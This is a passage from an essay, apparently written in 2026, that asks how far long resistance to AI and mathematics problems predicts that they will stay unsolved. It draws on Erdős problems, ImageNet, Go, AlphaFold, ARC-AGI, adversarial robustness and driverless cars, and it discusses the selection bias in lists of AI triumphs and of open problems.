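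A Lean proof does not by itself show that a problem has been solved, because a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the actual problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* makes a more serious complaint about another OpenAI announcement, on the theory behind particle physics. It argues that the Lean proof establishes a weak form of existence that the official statement of the prize problem specifically excludes.

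### Had anyone tried?

An "open" problem may be one that nobody has bothered with. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems that had been "open for decades". The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom corrected him. On Bloom's website, "open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

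Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI later solved were obscure, and mathematicians had forgotten them until his website made them popular. Small changes to well-known techniques were often enough to solve them. Some of the people working on them weren't professional mathematicians. Wouter van Doorn, one of the site's most prolific commenters, works for a customer-service company, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Such a problem may have stayed open for decades while people put very little effort into it.

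In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom roughly estimates that by August 2026 AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems as significant and difficult as his 68. He singles out three, numbers 90, 146 and 183, which were famous in their fields and the subject of numerous papers. These three, and probably most of the 17, are counterexamples to the idea that a problem experts have failed to solve for decades will stay unsolved for a few more years.

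Researchers have also given first-hand accounts from outside the Erdős problems. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes a theorem that he had partly proved in 2016 and always meant to finish. GPT-5.5 made little progress on it, but about a month later he received a proof from OpenAI's newer model. The proof began where his paper had left off. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers says that GPT 5.6 Pro twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem on which he had spent considerable time. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* reports that two of the October papers claim to settle a question about quantum magnets that the physicist Hal Tasaki began working on nearly 40 years ago.

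Nobody outside OpenAI can say how common such cases are among the 372, because nobody has published a count of how much earlier work each problem had received. OpenAI also hasn't published the list of problems its model failed on, though it says there are thousands. If the model failed on 3,000 problems, it made progress on about 11% of those it tried, and if it failed on 9,000, on about 4%. Sutherland wants OpenAI to release the list, which would show where the new methods have failed as well as the old ones. Those failures would be much better evidence of difficulty than a problem's age.

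Mathematicians did foresee one of the year's results. Navier–Stokes was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute listed in 2000. Six were still open, after decades of work on each, when OpenAI announced its solution to Navier–Stokes. Yet "everyone agreed that this would be the next one that got solved", Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Human mathematicians had been closing in on a solution, and people who followed their partial results could tell that this problem was closer to being solved than the others.

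## What became of other AI problems that resisted long effort?

AI researchers usually measure progress with shared tests, so for several famous problems we can look up the scores from just before they were solved. Some of these scores suggested that a solution was near, as the partial results on Navier–Stokes did, but others gave almost no sign of one.

### Image recognition

In 1966 a group at MIT planned to build a large part of a visual system in one summer. More than forty years later, programs were still bad at naming the objects in photographs. In the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, a program had five guesses to pick the main object in each photograph from 1,000 categories. The best entry failed on 28% of the photographs in 2010 and 26% in 2011.

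In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network, in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Its error rate was 15%, compared with 26% for the next-best team. By 2015 the best error rate was below 4%, while a person who had practised on the same categories had an error rate of about 5%.

Extending the trend in ImageNet error rates from 2010 and 2011 would have put a 15% error rate in about 2016, but AlexNet reached roughly that level in 2012. The data and hardware available to researchers were a better clue. AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design used to read handwritten digits since the late 1980s. By 2012 ImageNet had 1.2 million labelled photographs for training, and two graphics cards made for video games could train a large network in under a week. The earlier decades of failure were weak evidence against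 this solution, because the data and chips it needed hadn't existed.

### Go

Programmers began working on the board game Go in the 1960s. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, "maybe even longer". But the effort was small, since most of the programmers were hobbyists or members of small university teams.

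Progress in Go can be measured by how many extra stones a program needs at the start to beat a strong player. In 2008 a program with nine extra stones beat a professional. By 2012 four were enough, thanks to a new search method that judged a position by playing many partly random games from it. Then progress seemed to stall, and in 2014 the best programs still needed four stones. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of them, guessed that year that it might take another ten years for a program to beat a top professional without extra stones.

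It took less than two years. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined tree search with deep neural networks trained on human games, and used far more computing power than the hobbyists had. It beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. Extending a straight line through the handicaps of 2008 and 2014 would have predicted this for about 2019, three years too late but much closer than Hut's forecast of a century or Coulom's of a decade. The line rests on a handful of exhibition games, though, and the value of a handicap stone can vary.

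### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists had been trying since the 1970s to predict that shape from the sequence of amino acids. Every two years from 1994, a contest called CASP tested their programs on proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. Around a hundred groups entered a typical round, so researchers had put much more directed effort into this problem than into Go.

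CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures, scores predictions from 0 to 100, and about 90 is as good as a laboratory measurement. On the hardest proteins, the best programs had made little progress in a decade and scored around 40 in 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored 59 in 2018, and its successor scored 87 in 2020. John Moult, one of the contest's founders, said afterwards that he had wondered whether researchers would ever solve the problem.

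People who looked only at the main score had little reason to expect this, because that score hardly moved between 2014 and 2016. But specialists also measured one component of the problem, how well programs could compare the sequences of related proteins to guess which parts of a chain touch each other. The precision of the best guesses nearly doubled over the same period.

AlphaFold's success was also narrower than "solving protein folding" suggests. It predicted the final shapes of single proteins, but did not show how a chain folds or how most proteins fit together.

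### The ARC-AGI puzzles

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, that most people find easy. Each one shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20%. In June 2024 the organisers of a new contest, ARC Prize, declared that progress towards artificial general intelligence had stalled and that new ideas were needed.

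Six months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% with much more computing power. The puzzles arguably did need a new idea, as the organisers had said, since OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before answering. But the organisers were wrong to treat five years of slow progress as a sign that the idea was far away.

The designers replaced the test twice, and each new version fell faster:

| Version | Early score | Later score | Time between |
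|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 20% (2020) | 76% (December 2024) | Over four years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026) | Nine months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | Under six months |

The contest for ARC-AGI-2 shows that counting attempts can be misleading. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries between March and November 2025. The best scored 24%. Every entry had to run offline with a small, fixed amount of computing power. Laboratories without that limit soon had models that scored above 80%, though treating the contest entries as independent failures would have suggested that the test was almost unbeatable.

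ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. Chollet (2026) reports that people could solve all of the games, while leading AI systems scored below 1%. Scores were still below 1% a few weeks after the launch, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to figures relayed by the blogger ddxgz in *gap between human frontier models*.

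Then, on 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software through which a model plays the games. That harness lets a model keep whatever notes it chooses. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

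Some of the earlier failure was probably due to the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. The test also scores efficiency, so a model that learns to finish a game slowly gets little credit until it becomes faster. The harness and the efficiency scoring can both make a score look flat while the model is improving. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the harness, but Astra's two scores support its point.

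A high score also doesn't show that a model can cope with unfamiliar situations in general. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the organisers' warning that closed puzzles with fixed rules don't capture the complexity of the real world.

### Small changes to images

In 2013 researchers discovered that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Thirteen years later, this is still a problem even for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as cats and lorries.

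The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a classifier still gets right after a standard set of attacks has changed each colour value by up to about 3%. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public leaderboard for it. The best scores on CIFAR-10 rose steadily but slowly:

| Date | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | 65.9% |
| March 2021 | 66.6% |
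| 2023 | 71.1% |
| April 2024 | 74% |
| Mid-2024 | 75.3% |

The first two figures come from *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021), the next two from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and the last from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The gain averages about two and a half points a year.

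Robustness also makes classifiers less accurate on unaltered pictures. The most robust classifier gets 93.6% of them right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, so it makes about thirteen times as many mistakes.

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing power would solve the problem. They trained classifiers of different sizes on different amounts of data, fitted curves to the results, and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They estimated that reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their largest training run. A billionfold increase is about thirty doublings, which would take about thirty years if researchers doubled the computing power every year. Better methods could shorten this a great deal, and Bartoldson and colleagues say the problem needs them.

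They tested people in a small study and estimated that human performance levels off near 90% as well. In about a tenth of the altered pictures, the change was so large that the original label no longer fitted. A classifier that scored 100% would have to call a picture a horse when people saw something else. A perfect score is therefore undesirable as well as impossible, and the real gap is about 15 points instead of 25.

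It is hard to judge how much effort people have made. Bunzel counts 98 robust models on this leaderboard and 186 on the four he studied. But the training runs were tiny compared with those for leading language models, and many of the models were variations on one method, training a classifier on altered pictures. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. That may be because nobody has been able to beat it, or because researchers have moved on to protecting language models and stopped submitting. If few people were trying, two years without a new record is only weak evidence that the problem is difficult.

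### Driverless cars

In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across 142 miles of desert, and the best vehicle covered about seven. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. Google started a driverless car project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience driverless cars within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million robotaxis by the following year.

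The people who made these forecasts had money, good engineers and a huge market to win. Even on a generous reading, Brin's forecast was too optimistic by about three years, because Waymo, as Google's project is now called, opened its fully driverless taxis to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Musk's was much further off. The argument that somebody will soon solve a problem because so much money is at stake therefore failed badly.

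In October 2022 *Bloomberg Businessweek* ran an article headlined "Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere". But UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that Waymo was providing about 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024 and more than 500,000 by early 2026, in 15 markets. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) describes state data showing that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026. Nearly half of its miles there were driven without a passenger, so the business may need more improvement than the technology does.

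Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, with 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026). A company should not be the only judge of its own safety, but the *Los Angeles Times* analysed federal data and also found a falling crash rate (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

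Freeways have been harder for Waymo. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction sites, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed freeway rides in July. On 11 November, the state barred it from freeways because its cars had driven into construction sites again. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists other problems since late 2025, including cars passing stopped school buses and entering flooded streets.

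Each of these faults may be fixable, but new ones keep appearing. One could reasonably call self-driving solved for taxi rides across San Francisco but still unsolved, after more than twenty years, for driving anywhere in any conditions.

### "Good at overcoming obstacles"

In *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares draw on some of the same history. They describe the successes of AlexNet, AlphaGo and GPT-3, the language model whose descendants became ChatGPT, and conclude that if any obstacles to superintelligence remain, researchers "will probably surmount them".

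They also chose a current failure, which makes the claim easier to check. In July 2025 they wrote that language models were struggling to play the video game Pokémon, and warned readers not to take much comfort from that. A year later OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed. This supports their reasoning, although one game is a small test and OpenAI was reporting on its own model.

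The three successes give much less support to a forecast of "soon", because a field can be good at overcoming obstacles and still need twenty years for the next one. By Yudkowsky and Soares's own account, computers struggled for decades to tell a cat from a car, and nineteen years passed between Deep Blue and AlphaGo. They admit that nobody knows how long any remaining obstacles would take to overcome.

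The successes also share a cause, since AlexNet, AlphaGo, AlphaFold and GPT-3 all used deep neural networks, which became practical once there was enough data and computing power. As with failures that share a method, this makes them weaker evidence than independent successes would be. They show that deep learning was a powerful idea with many uses, but it is harder to learn from them whether deep learning will overcome the next obstacle, or how quickly researchers can find another idea as good.

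The list's largest weakness is that it contains only successes. To judge how good a field is at overcoming obstacles, we need to know how many it faced.

### Two misleading lists

Suppose that in 2010 there were 100 AI problems that had each resisted ten years of work. Researchers solved 20 of them by 2015 and another 10 by 2020, and 70 were still open. In 2020, one writer lists the triumphs and another lists the problems that AI still can't solve. Their readers see very different records:

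| List | Problems | Solved within five years | Solved within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triumphs | 30 | 67% | 100% |
| Problems still open | 70 | 0% | 0% |
| All the problems | 100 | 20% | 30% |

Both lists are accurate, but a reader who sees only the triumphs will think that old problems are usually solved within five years, and one who sees only the open problems will think they are never solved. In 2010, the right forecast for one of these problems was a 20% chance of a solution within five years, which can't be worked out from either list alone.

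Lists of open problems also overrepresent slow ones. Suppose ten new problems appear every year, of which five take two years to solve and five take twenty. At any moment, ten of the quick problems and a hundred of the slow ones are open. The quick problems are half of all those that appear but only 9% of those on the list. A person who judges the difficulty of a new problem from the list will therefore be far too pessimistic. For a problem that is already three years old, this bias disappears, because all the quick ones of that age have been solved.

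When models get close to solving one version of the ARC puzzles, the designers publish a harder one, so a reader who looks only at the newest test usually finds AI doing badly. Similarly, playing Pokémon went in a single year from an example sceptics gave of AI's failures to one enthusiasts gave of its successes.

Abandoned projects tend to drop off lists of both AI's triumphs and its open problems. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year programme, which cost several hundred million dollars, to build computers that could reason and hold conversations. It didn't reach those goals, and few people now include it in either list. If many projects ended this way, even the two lists combined would make AI research look more successful than it was.

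To get a fair sample, somebody has to list the problems before the outcomes are known, using a rule that doesn't depend on fame. They should also write down what will count as solving each problem and estimate how much work people have already done on it. Then they have to follow every problem to the same date, including the dull and abandoned ones. The 68 Erdős conjectures come close to this standard, but they lack a good record of earlier effort. I know of no comparable list for AI problems, and without one, nobody can say what share of those that have resisted five years of serious work are solved in the next three.

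### Which signs were visible beforehand?

Even a biased set of cases can suggest what to look for. The table counts ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 separately and includes five problems that were solved quickly and two that remain unsolved or were solved late.

| Problem | Scores just beforehand | New input | Clear measure | Opponent who adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Rising slowly | Labelled photographs, faster chips | Yes | No |
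| Go | Rising, then flat | Deep networks, much more computing | Yes | Only during a match |
| Protein structure | Flat, but one component rising | Sequence data, deep networks | Yes | No |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Rising from a low level | Models that reason at length | Yes | No |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Flat, near zero | A stronger general model | Yes | No |
| Small changes to images | Rising slowly | Millions of computer-made training images | Yes | Yes |
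| Driverless cars | Rising, but hard to interpret | Driving data, better networks | No | No |

Rising scores do not distinguish the problems that had a breakthrough from those that did not. Robust accuracy rose for years without a breakthrough, while scores on ARC-AGI-3 were near zero a few months before Astra. Where we can fit a trend to earlier results, as for ImageNet and Go, it predicted success later than it came. But people remember these cases because something sudden happened, so we would need to include all the trends that continued as expected or slowed down before concluding that trends are too cautious.

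All five successes had a new input, but so did both of the other cases. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best classifier on 300 million artificial pictures and gained three points. New data or computing power probably matters most when a known method can use it, as convolutional networks could in 2012. But an observer in 2010 would have had to pick that method from many that looked just as good.

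Clear measures help researchers see which ideas work. An ImageNet team could find out in an afternoon whether a change had helped, but early makers of driverless cars could not, because serious crashes are rare. At the rates in Waymo's report, a car as safe as a human driver would have about four crashes with injuries in a million miles, and a car twice as safe would have about two. Luck could easily hide that difference. Companies needed tens of millions of miles to measure their progress well, and they couldn't safely drive those miles without a human at the wheel until the cars were already good.

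We are also more likely to notice success when a problem has a clear measure. Everybody could see that AlphaGo had won. If researchers had made equal progress on a problem without a score, people might still be arguing about whether they had succeeded, and the problem would be missing from lists of AI successes.

An opponent who adapts makes a problem harder in another way, because each defence has to survive attacks that people design after seeing it. New attacks can therefore undo progress. Croce and colleagues report that their standard set of attacks lowered almost all the robustness figures that earlier researchers had published. AlphaFold didn't face this difficulty, because proteins don't adapt in response to its predictions.

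Go programs have been far better than any human player since 2017. But Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest, and by 2023 it was winning more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Ordinary amateurs could beat the new program, because it was good only at exploiting KataGo's mistakes. So Go is solved against strong humans who play normally, but perhaps not against opponents who have studied the machine.

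The table suggests that problems give way quickly when they have a clear measure and no opponent who keeps adapting to the solution. All five of the problems that gave way quickly had both advantages, and the other two each lacked one. This rule makes sense, but it came from looking at these seven cases, and many different rules could fit so few cases. A sign that has nothing to do with success, and has a one-half chance of being present in each case, would still divide the five from the two perfectly one time in 64. If someone tries twenty such signs, there is a 27% chance that at least one will divide them perfectly, and the chance is higher if rules that combine two signs are also tried.

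The share of successes proves even less. If the seven problems had been picked at random, and we had started with no opinion about the success rate, five successes would imply a 95% probability that the rate was between about 35% and 91%. But they weren't picked at random. Replacing Go with a household robot that can cook in any kitchen would change the count to four out of seven, and a sceptic could easily find unsolved problems to replace the other six.
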